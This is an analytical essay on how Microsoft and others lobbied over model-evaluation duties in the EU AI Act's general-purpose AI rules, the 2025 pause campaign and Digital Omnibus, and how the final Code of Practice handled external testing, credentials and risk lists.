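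Microsoft's position is weakest where a developer runs its own products and can watch how people use them. Even there, Microsoft opposed compulsory monitoring, arguing that other parts of the Act already regulate AI systems. For manipulation it cited Article 5, which bans manipulative techniques, but the ban does not require anyone to find out beforehand whether a model is good at manipulating people. Microsoft's own safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes model-level assessments as necessary but not sufficient.

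The April paper is more specific about languages. Microsoft wrote that developers lack the data and instruments to measure systemic risks at scale in languages other than English. It wanted multilingual tests to cover only the languages a developer claims to support, instead of all major European languages, and it wanted the industry to develop these tests jointly. The lack of data and instruments does limit what a developer can test well, but claimed support is a commercial decision and a poor guide to where the risk lies. A model may be fluent in a language that its developer never advertised, and an attacker can use that language.

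### April: evaluations as a reason to drop a report

Microsoft also relied on evaluations to oppose a duty in the third draft. A developer would have had to send the AI Office an adequacy assessment within four weeks of notifying it of a systemic-risk model. The assessment would have covered the capabilities the developer expected, the possible risks, and its plans for assessing and reducing them. Since the Act allows two weeks for the notification, the assessment could have been due six weeks after a company learned that a model would cross the threshold.

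Microsoft wrote in the April paper that training would in most cases still be under way at that point. It said an early assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture", whereas the later evaluations "enable a much clearer and more useful look" at the model's risks. Microsoft wanted the AI Office to rely on the developer's framework and on the report that accompanies the model's release.

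A regulator can learn more from an immature method than from a forecast, so this does not contradict the remark about nascent science. But an early report could still be useful, because the AI Office would learn what a company expected and how it planned to test for it while there was still time to object to the plan. Evaluations that arrive shortly before release come too late for that, however clear they are.

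### June: which models the rules should cover

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the three-page paper of 23 June, is about the Commission's guidelines on the scope of the rules. Pollet (2025), in *BSA Submits Comments on EU Commission's GPAI Guidelines*, gave 22 May as the deadline for comments to the Commission. Part of Microsoft's paper is written as an answer to a consultation question, so the ministry was probably reading arguments the Commission already had.

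Asked whether training computation is currently the best metric for a model's generality and capabilities, Microsoft answered that capability evaluations are better because they measure these directly. But it also wrote that relying fully on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, would not give companies legal certainty. Many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. New benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there is no standardised approach. Microsoft therefore accepted computation as the main metric for now, with a capabilities-based approach as an "optional alternative", and recommended relying more on evaluations as they improve.

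*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using computation as a first filter because regulators can quantify it early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. The paper accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk. Its point about timing fits Microsoft's remark in April that the clearest evaluations come late. This suggests using computation to decide which models need closer examination, and evaluations to examine them.

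Microsoft acknowledged that a computation threshold catches some weak models and misses some strong ones whose developers trained them efficiently. A compulsory capability test could correct both errors, but an optional one would mostly correct the first, because a developer whose model falls below the threshold has no reason to volunteer for extra duties.

Microsoft also asked the Commission to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, ideally before the duties began in August. It argued that the existing figure covered models less capable than those lawmakers had intended to regulate. Because the Code's text arrived late, Microsoft also requested a grace period for companies that signed it.

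In the June paper, Microsoft also proposed relaxing a condition for modified models. Under the third draft, a developer could avoid repeating the safety work on a model derived from one that had already gone through the Code's process. One condition was that the new version score no higher than the original, within a negligible margin of error, on all state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft thought it should be enough to meet this test in a majority of relevant categories and suggested six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long inputs, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. A modified model could then improve in autonomy and software engineering, two abilities that matter for cyberattacks, and still meet the condition. The other conditions would still apply, including that nobody could reasonably expect the modification to increase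 general capabilities.

Microsoft's reason was to avoid depending too heavily on any one benchmark, and that concern has some basis. If a developer runs 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing an increase that isn't real, a modified model that is no better than the original has a 64 per cent chance of appearing better on at least one (1 − 0.95^20). But a wider margin of error would prevent most of these false alarms without ignoring large gains in two categories out of six.

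### Does one view fit all three papers?

| Paper | Subject | Microsoft's view of the tests or norms | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Access for outside evaluators | Norms are still evolving | Flexible forms of access |
| April | External assessment | Science and standards are nascent | Encouragement, no requirement |
| April | Evaluators' credentials | No verifiable standards | Optional criteria |
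| April | Harmful manipulation | Hard to measure in the model alone | Removal from the mandatory list |
| April | Multilingual tests | Too few data and instruments | Only languages the developer claims to support |
| April | Early adequacy assessment | Later evaluations are clearer | No separate assessment |
| June | Computation threshold | Evaluations are the best metric, benchmarks are unsettled | Optional capability route, higher threshold |
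| June | Modified models | No single benchmark should decide | Parity in most categories |

One view that does fit is that evaluations can be the best evidence available about a model and still be too immature for the law to dictate who runs them, with which credentials and by which method. The best of several poor measures may still be poor. Microsoft also valued such tests before the dispute. It wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that it and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. On this reading, Microsoft's position in 2025 was that developers may use immature tests but regulators should not require them.

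That rule also suits Microsoft well, because a company can use an optional test when the result helps and skip it otherwise. Every change in the table would reduce or loosen someone's duties. This proves little by itself, since companies write lobbying papers to ask for relief. It matters more that Microsoft did not follow its premises where they supported heavier duties. The lack of agreed testing standards is also a reason to doubt a developer's internal results, and efficient training is a reason to regulate some models below the threshold. In April Microsoft cited missing standards as an argument against compulsory outside assessment, yet in June it was willing to let results in a majority of benchmark categories help exempt a modified model from further safety work.

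Microsoft therefore took a coherent position in the three papers but applied it selectively. It is unclear from them whether it did so out of calculation or because its lobbyists only wrote about the rules that bothered them. Microsoft never asked in these papers for the EU to drop the basic duty to evaluate. Better science would not have resolved its legal objection to compulsory external assessment. On credentials, however, Microsoft said that verifiable standards would change the situation. Its response once such standards exist will be better evidence of how much the scientific argument mattered to it.

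## Did the calls to postpone the rules rest on the same argument?

The calls to postpone the rules mostly rested on other arguments. Between April and July 2025, the US government, trade associations, several European governments and dozens of chief executives pressed the Commission to stop, delay or rewrite parts of the rules. They complained about missing standards and guidance, complexity, and damage to Europe's competitiveness. In the parts of their appeals that are public, nobody argued that tests of dangerous capabilities give unreliable results. A pause long enough for a committee to write a standard might not make such tests any more reliable.

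### The US letter against the Code

In late April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the third draft of the Code. According to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), the mission wanted the Commission not to adopt the Code in its current form, which is not strictly a call for delay.

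The letter has never been published, so its contents are known only through journalists. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes from a copy that Politico obtained. The mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and wanted changes "to better enable AI innovation". *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) cites a person familiar with the letter, who said the mission also called the Code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the Act as a whole, and offered EU officials access to its technology experts.

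The reported objections therefore concern legal overreach, burden and innovation, much like the companies' own comments on the Code. The similarity may not be a coincidence, since Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had said publicly in February that the company would make sure the US administration understood its experience in Europe. The full letter may still contain a technical objection to evaluation that reporters did not quote.

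A week later the Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 May for the Code. CCIA's Boniface de Champris told Haeck that the drafters had lost months to debates beyond the Act's agreed scope. Industry itself took part in many of those debates. The Code's delay soon became an argument for postponing the law.

### June: rules without standards

On 6 June, EU ministers discussed a pause. Poland had proposed one, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said the same day that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules took effect. She would not rule out postponing parts of the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*). In *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters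 still unclear*, Andrews also pointed out an administrative problem: some countries had not yet set up a lead authority to enforce the Act.

Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, backed the Polish proposal. They called the Act's language too broad and its obligations unclear, and wrote that compliance demands were already penalising developers and small businesses. These are objections to how lawmakers wrote the Act, and a finished technical standard would resolve only some of them.

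Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson made the simplest version of the standards argument when he told his parliament that it was confusing for the Act to come into force "without there being common standards", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* His office confirmed the criticism on 25 June and told Privacy Daily, in *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025), that he would raise a pause with other EU leaders that week. He was the first head of government to call for a pause. BetaNews' *EU urged to pause rollout of new AI rules* reports that he also worried that Europe would fall behind technologically and that some applications would never reach its market.

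In his reported remarks, Kristersson did not distinguish the rules for general-purpose models from those for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit assessment or built into products such as medical devices. The distinction matters for his argument because model developers were due to get the Code as a stopgap.

CCIA Europe applied the argument directly to general-purpose models. On 26 June it urged EU leaders to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place", and complained that the rules for these models, due on 2 August, still lacked essential guidance. It warned that a rushed start would endanger the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030.

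Two weeks later, the drafters delivered the final Code, which was the main piece of missing guidance. CCIA Europe still asked for more time. That was not necessarily inconsistent, since its June statement had also called for a "fair compliance window". But by then it was complaining about too little time, no longer about missing rules.

### The clock-stop letter

The best-known appeal came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 110 organisations led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Nearly 50 chief executives signed its open letter of 3 July, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*. The list on the coalition's website now has 58 names, including several from trade associations.

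The signatories asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. They wanted it to cover high-risk systems, whose rules were due in August 2026, as well as general-purpose models. They complained mainly about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which they believed threatened both European AI developers and other industries' ability to use AI at scale. They added that standards and guidelines were still in development and that the Code had not appeared.

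The signatories also wanted to use the two years for "further simplification of the new rules". Because they wanted the rules themselves changed, finished standards alone would not have fully met their request.

Most of the companies that signed the letter would never have had to carry out the disputed evaluations. Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa and the sugar producer Südzucker use AI but do not build frontier models. The model developers that signed include Mistral and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs. A retailer or an airline does not have to worry about whether a bioweapons test is reliable, which may be why the letter doesn't mention the issue.

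More than 30 start-up founders and investors wrote separately and called the legislation "a rushed ticking time bomb", Verdict reported. They feared that member states would apply the rules on general-purpose models inconsistently, which would benefit rich US companies. This fear makes more sense for products built on a model than for the models themselves, because the Commission alone supervises the models.

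| Appeal | Request | Standards or guidance missing | Complexity or burden | Competitiveness or innovation | Unreliable evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Mission, April | No adoption of the Code as drafted | Not in reported extracts | Yes | Yes | Not in reported extracts |
| Kristersson, June | Pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in reported remarks |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Pause until the framework is complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
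| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | Two-year pause and simpler rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### How a missing standard differs from an immature science

Standards and a mature science of evaluation can exist without each other. A standard sets out what a company should do for a regulator to accept its work, while a mature science would let everyone know whether a test result reflects the real danger.

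Even if researchers agreed that the right way to test a model's hacking ability is to give it ordinary tools and a practice network to attack, companies could still differ over how many attempts the model gets, how long each attempt lasts and which score is alarming. Without an agreed way to show compliance, a company that tested carefully could not be sure in advance that its results would satisfy the AI Office.

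Agreeing on a standard test would not guarantee that it measures the risk. Suppose a committee settles on a hundred multiple-choice questions about virology. Every developer could run the same test and document it perfectly, but a high score might reflect only textbook knowledge and be weak evidence that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

The two problems also call for different remedies. A committee can finish a standard, so a pause until it does has at least an identifiable end, and interim guidance can fill much of the gap. Research into measurement has no completion date, and guidance can't make a poor test reliable. Anyone who wanted to postpone the evaluation duty because the science was immature would have needed to say how good the science had to become, and nobody did so in the public appeals.

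The problems overlap in Article 55, which asks for protocols that are both standardised and state of the art. If researchers don't know how to measure a risk, a standards committee has no reliable procedure to write down, and the standard is delayed because the science is immature. Bitkom's complaint about societal risks came close to this argument. Even without a reliable way to measure a risk, a committee could standardise part of the work, such as what a developer must record and who must review it.

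Standards can also be late because committees start late, members disagree, or drafts need several rounds of comment. To make the complaint about late standards a scientific one, its supporters would have had to show that committees were stuck because nobody knew how to measure the risks. CCIA Europe and the Champions' signatories did not try to show this, and there is no sign of such an argument in Kristersson's reported remarks.

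### The replies

The Commission refused to postpone the rules on 4 July, the day after the clock-stop letter. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists, as quoted in Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He explained that the Commission had "legal deadlines established in a legal text". He did not dispute that standards were late or defend the quality of the evaluations, which the letter had not questioned.

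The refusal to postpone the rules still left room for delay. The Act already put off enforcement for general-purpose models by a year, and IAPP reported that Regnier had indicated the Commission might also delay implementation of the Code until the end of 2025. The refusal was based on deadlines in the legal text, which lawmakers could change, and another spokesperson said that all options remained open for a planned package of changes to EU digital law.

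On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts answered the campaign in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and the other signatories included Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC. The signatories called the standards argument "especially regrettable" because they held industry mainly responsible for the delay in writing the standards.

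If they were right, a postponement would reward companies for their own delays and give them a reason to delay again. But the letter contains no evidence for the charge. The reports it cites on this point concern industry's influence over the standards and the Code, and a company can greatly influence a committee without delaying its work. The charge also doesn't apply to small firms that never had a seat on a committee.

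The signatories saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and they asked for a full impact assessment of any change. They did not discuss whether evaluations work. CDT Europe signed even though it had earlier doubted the evidence for catastrophic risks. It evidently did not consider those doubts a reason to delay the law.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable but that a long one would deprive the regulation of the momentum it needs.

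### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The argument that standards were missing succeeded for high-risk systems. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause in October 2025, when Denmark chaired the Council, in terms similar to Kristersson's. She said companies lacked the right guidelines and standards, and asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Agence Europe reported her remarks in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

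On 19 November, four and a half months after ruling out a pause, the Commission sent the European Parliament and Council a proposal to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. It did not carry out the impact assessment that civil society had requested. It said the amendments were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers kept the delay but replaced the link to standards with fixed dates. Rules for systems in listed sensitive uses moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. Both delays are shorter than the two years the chief executives had wanted. Fixed dates let companies plan and remove any advantage in holding up a standard,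 but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

Lawmakers gave several reasons for postponing the rules in recital 40. They cited missing standards, late common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), late alternative guidance, and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". They feared that these delays would make compliance much more expensive. They did not cite unreliable methods of measuring risk as a reason.

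The Omnibus does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which set out the duties on general-purpose models, including the evaluation duty. It also leaves unchanged the fines for model providers and the 2027 deadline for older models. The law firm Steptoe reads the Omnibus the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Providers of existing generative AI products did get four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as artificial, but that duty concerns labelling, not evaluation.

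The Omnibus changed only Article 56(6) in Chapter V. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding decision, but it still has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Lawmakers considered formal approval unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines, so it did not leave the large developers with a weaker regulator.

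During the negotiations on the Omnibus, lobbyists asked for a broader delay. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper from that period in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended also pausing the rules on general-purpose models until at least August 2028. The stated aims were to make room for a "competitiveness-driven review" and to give companies legal certainty. The Code had been available for months by then, and the paper does not mention missing standards or the state of evaluation science.

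Lawmakers did not explain in the recitals why they left general-purpose models out of the delay, but the reasons they gave for delaying the high-risk rules fit those models poorly. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so it did not matter that national authorities were late, and the Code had supplied guidance. The duties had applied since August 2025, so a delay would have meant suspending rules already in force. A harmonised standard for model evaluation was still missing, but lawmakers evidently did not think this justified a delay for developers who had a working substitute.

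## What happened to the disputed duties in the final Code?

The final Code of July 2025 kept compulsory external evaluation, the duty that industry opposed most. This duty has two exceptions, including one for developers who look for qualified evaluators and find none. The drafters dropped the rules on fixed shares of engineering time and on testing in several languages, and they removed discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess. They kept harmful manipulation on the list and made the duty to look for unlisted risks stricter.

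### The drafts compared

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) outlined most of the duties. Eight months later, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) settled the wording of the Safety and Security chapter.

| Duty | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
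|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only where a model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | Compulsory unless the model is sufficiently safe | Compulsory, with exceptions for similar models and failed searches |
| External testing after release | Developers enable it "as appropriate" | Non-restrictive access and legal protection for testers | Developers facilitate exploratory assessment | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators, except for similar models |
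| Evaluators' access before release | Enough time, access and computation | Engineering support added, with progress towards access to model internals | Emphasis on access to internals | Access to internals as appropriate, usually for at least 20 business days |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Qualified for the risk | Machine-learning skills and subject expertise | Specific credentials, such as a PhD | Similar credentials, as indications only |
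| Engineering time | No fixed share | Targets of 75, 33 and 10 per cent | No numerical targets | Adequate staff and budgets |
| Adequacy assessment | Yearly | Within four weeks of notification or every six months | Within four weeks of notification | Framework due within four weeks, assessment at least yearly |
| Near misses | Compulsory reports | Reports encouraged | Commitment mentions only serious incidents | Reported if connected to a serious incident |
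| Languages | Tests reflect European diversity | Major European languages, or others the model is claimed to support | Major European languages | No specific rule |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory, broadly worded | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory, more narrowly worded |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | An example to consider |
| Search for other risks | Developers may add risks | Developers consider a further list | Developers select significant risks | Compulsory structured search |

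A company's demand did not necessarily cause the change that followed it. The drafters received hundreds of comments on each draft, many of them conflicting, and had their own reasons for revising the text. Their explanations are better evidence of why the text changed. The second draft includes one after most commitments, but the reasons for later changes are often unclear.

### What developers told the drafters

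The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that providers, in particular, objected to strict mandates for external assessment "given that the ecosystem remains nascent". Providers also feared that the rule would amount to a system of official approval before release, and called external assessment potentially unnecessary and onerous. So developers used the immaturity argument in the confidential consultation, although few of their public papers contain it. The draft doesn't name the companies. The "ecosystem" here is the supply of outside assessors, so the remark does not show that developers thought the tests themselves were unreliable.

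In the first draft, before anyone had commented on a text, the drafters asked how the Code could "take into account the current immaturity of the industry" of third-party evaluators. They might well have made some allowance for it without any lobbying.

The drafters also used the science's immaturity as a reason to ask more of providers. In the first and second drafts, they cited its "nascency" when asking providers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, so that outside researchers could help improve the science. Providers replied that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters cited this feedback when they allowed more redaction in the second draft. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues require only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

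The drafters had received demands both to tighten the rules on external assessment and to make it voluntary. The second draft required it only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if the developer lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A developer that could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith search could rely on internal work and explain why. The drafters considered this consistent with recital 114, which companies read differently.

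Microsoft's April 2025 proposal used much the same conditions as the second draft, but it required outside assessors only when a model posed additional risk and its developer lacked expertise. The second draft required them when either condition was met, so a highly skilled developer with an unusually capable new model would have needed them. The final rule doesn't exempt a developer for having its own experts.

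### The external-evaluation rule, step by step

The final rule applies before a systemic-risk model goes on the market, and it adds outside evaluators to the developer's internal testing. A developer that has signed the Code proceeds as follows:

1. It takes each systemic risk separately. The same model may need outside testing for cyberattacks and be exempt for manipulation.
2. It checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. If so, the developer needs no outside evaluators for that risk.
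3. Otherwise it looks for qualified evaluators, early enough for them to take part. The Code's example of an adequate search includes a public call that stays open for 20 business days.
4. If it finds them, it gives them suitable access, information, time and resources. If the search fails, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
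5. It reports the outcome to the AI Office in its Model Report, the safety document due when the model goes on the market. The report has to explain the choice of evaluators or show why an exception applied.

Evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and keep information secure. If they need confidential business information, they must agree to protect it. They must also not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code does not define when payment becomes financial dependence, which could matter for a small testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company.

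#### The exception for similar models

To use this exception, a developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The final text does not include Microsoft's suggestion that parity in most categories should be enough.

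The Code is more lenient about which models can serve as the reference. Normally, the reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve without that assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The exception mostly helps developers releasing smaller models or modest updates. A new flagship model will usually beat its predecessors on benchmarks for skills such as programming, so its developer will find it hard to claim an exemption from outside cyber testing.

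#### The exception for failed searches

This exception addresses the complaint that qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that searches properly and finds none may still release its model, and small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help. The duty still applies to developers that can find a qualified evaluator. As more evaluators become available, fewer searches will fail, so nobody has to decide in advance when the field is mature enough for the duty to begin.

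The weakness is that the developer runs the search, so it could set such a tight schedule, or demand such costly security, that no suitable evaluator applies. It would then have to justify the failed search to the AI Office, which can question the terms it set. The developer also decides how much extra uncertainty to allow for, and the Code gives no figure.

The temptation is greater because a call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. Most of that wait can overlap with training if the developer starts looking early enough, but a developer that starts after training may have to delay the release or cut the outside work short.

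### Access and credentials

Under the final Code, evaluators should, where appropriate, be able to see a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works). They should also be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise they might measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests but learn little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals. The developer can consider security risks when deciding how to protect this access.

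The drafters dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access", which Microsoft had objected to in February, from the rules on testing after release, but spelled out what developers must provide. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the chains of thought of both. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt.

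A developer must publish its criteria for selecting these evaluators and may not retaliate against them if they follow basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. The Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had suggested 60 days. According to the drafters, few respondents had objected to testing after release, so industry mainly resisted testers who might delay a launch.

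The rules on credentials changed in the direction eco and Microsoft wanted. Samwald and colleagues call the qualifications "indicative" and accept equivalent research or engineering experience in place of a PhD. People can also qualify if they have designed a published and widely used evaluation, or if they have three years of relevant work experience, or equivalent experience if the field is too new. This flexibility suits a young profession, since good testers may have learned the job before universities taught it.

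### Engineering hours and languages

In the second draft, the drafters proposed that developers spend as much as 75 per cent of the engineering hours of their largest non-safety project on elicitation for the most serious risks. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or instructions. The target for lower risks was 33 per cent. Larger companies would also have spent 10 per cent of all research hours on exploratory safety research. The drafters called all these figures preliminary and invited comments.

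Such targets are easy to check but are a poor measure of quality, since a company can spend many hours running a bad test. Without them, a regulator has to judge whether a developer tried hard enough. The European Commission's third draft contained no numerical targets, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final text. They wrote that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". They did not mention Microsoft's objection or the state of the science.

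The final chapter asks for adequate staffing and engineering budgets, and it requires the developer's elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. For example, if a criminal group could plausibly connect a model to hacking software, testing the model without such software is not enough. The effort required therefore depends on the threat, although people can disagree about what an attacker could do.

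The final Code removed the rule on languages entirely, but developers must still test a model in conditions that match its expected use and the abilities of likely attackers. That requirement can support an argument for multilingual testing where the risk calls for it. For example, a company that markets a chatbot in Poland would struggle to justify testing manipulation only in English.

### Early assessments and near misses

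In the second draft, the drafters explained that an early adequacy assessment would show developers where their practices fell short while they still had time to fix them. Microsoft later objected that a model-specific assessment during training would be premature. In the final Code, the deadline applies to the safety framework itself, which a developer must approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

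The framework must include the developer's estimates of when its models will exceed the highest risk level that its existing models have reached. The AI Office therefore still gets an early forecast, but no longer a separate assessment of what a particular model may do. The developer reviews its framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

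The first draft made it compulsory to report near misses. A near miss is a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, such as a model giving someone a working plan for an attack that the police then prevent. The drafters noticed that the general commitment mentioned only serious incidents while the detailed measure also covered near misses, so they made near-miss reports voluntary in the second draft. They did not present the change as a concession to industry, and they wrote that respondents had been positive about the incident rules overall.

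Under the final Code, a near miss alone does not trigger an incident report. A report can include data on near misses if they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. A near miss can also oblige a developer to review its framework or update its Model Report. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss before any harm occurs, but only if the developer thinks it undermines the earlier safety assessment.

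### Which risks developers must look for

The final Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation.

The definition of manipulation became narrower. In the first draft, it included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. In the final text, it covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This partly addresses the complaint that the term was too broad to test, but not the objection that manipulation depends on who uses a model and how.

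Discrimination is no longer a compulsory risk, but non-discrimination is still among the examples that developers must draw on when they list possible systemic risks. They then analyse the list to decide which risks are systemic. A developer may therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, which it could not do with cyberattack. Google and Microsoft had asked for the earlier move to the optional list. They may have had some influence, but the drafters may also have decided that the risk came more from products than from a model's most advanced capabilities.

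The rules on open-ended risk identification became stricter, contrary to what industry wanted. The first draft said developers "may" identify risks beyond the listed ones, though it also asked them to explore models for new dangers. The final chapter requires them to run a structured search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider past incidents and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel of independent experts, then write scenarios for each risk they identify. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Bitkom's protest on the day of publication therefore concerned a real duty, though the drafters left developers considerable freedom in how to carry it out.

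### How the Code deals with immature methods

In the final recitals, as in the drafts, Samwald and colleagues admit that evaluation methods are unsettled and appeal to the precautionary principle. Under that principle, uncertainty is a reason for more care, so a developer can't treat the lack of a good test as evidence of safety.

The Code relies mainly on a standard that changes as the field advances. Developers must use evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. It distinguishes this from "best practice", the methods that providers themselves accept as best, so companies can't satisfy the rule just by agreeing among themselves on an easy test. The final definition of "state of the art" is more flexible than the second draft's, but vaguer. That draft had tied it to what most AI safety researchers would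 accept as the best indicators, which would have been hard to establish without surveying them.

The Code names possible methods, including question sets, simulations and uplift studies, but does not prescribe any of them. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help. Whatever the method, the results must be accurate within the test, reproducible by others and informative about behaviour outside the test.

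That last requirement, external validity, is the hardest to meet with immature methods, and read literally it might demand more than the science can deliver. The Code's definition makes it more manageable, because developers may support a claim of validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. This encourages them to be candid about a test's limits, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger.

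Developers must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities and for how accurate similar assessments have been. If a company's earlier tests repeatedly underestimated its models, it should leave a larger margin below its danger level next time. But each company chooses its own danger levels and the size of the margin, and may express a risk estimate in words such as "moderate". Two companies with the same test result could therefore reach different decisions, and both could claim to have followed the Code.

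To catch mistakes, the Code requires a developer to update its Model Report if later research discredits a test and so undermines the developer's case that the risk is acceptable. The developer must also send a new report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe.

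In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews of the Code itself, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the drafting but did not say which compromises settled which disputes.

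### Who signed and who refused

Most large developers signed the Code. By signing, Microsoft accepted compulsory external evaluation, which it had opposed three months before the Code was published. The exceptions may have made this requirement easier to accept.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It announced that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. The chapter it accepted is the one that contains every duty in the table above. For xAI, at least, immature evaluation science was not a sufficient reason to stay out.

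Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He was again objecting to overreach rather than to the quality of the tests.

### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office can use the enforcement powers that began in August 2026 to check a developer's results. It can start with the Model Reports, in which developers must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities and what resources the testers had. Developers must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs per evaluation. Five samples are enough to reveal a gross error, such as a model that refused every question, but too few to find occasional problems reliably. If a software fault spoiled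 one run in ten, five samples would include a spoiled run only about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but someone then has to examine it.

The drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough specialists for this work. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs praised its technical staff but called for the AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wanted faster recruitment and much higher pay for technical experts, following the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also wanted a foresight unit, because constant urgent deadlines meant that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking frontier AI development.

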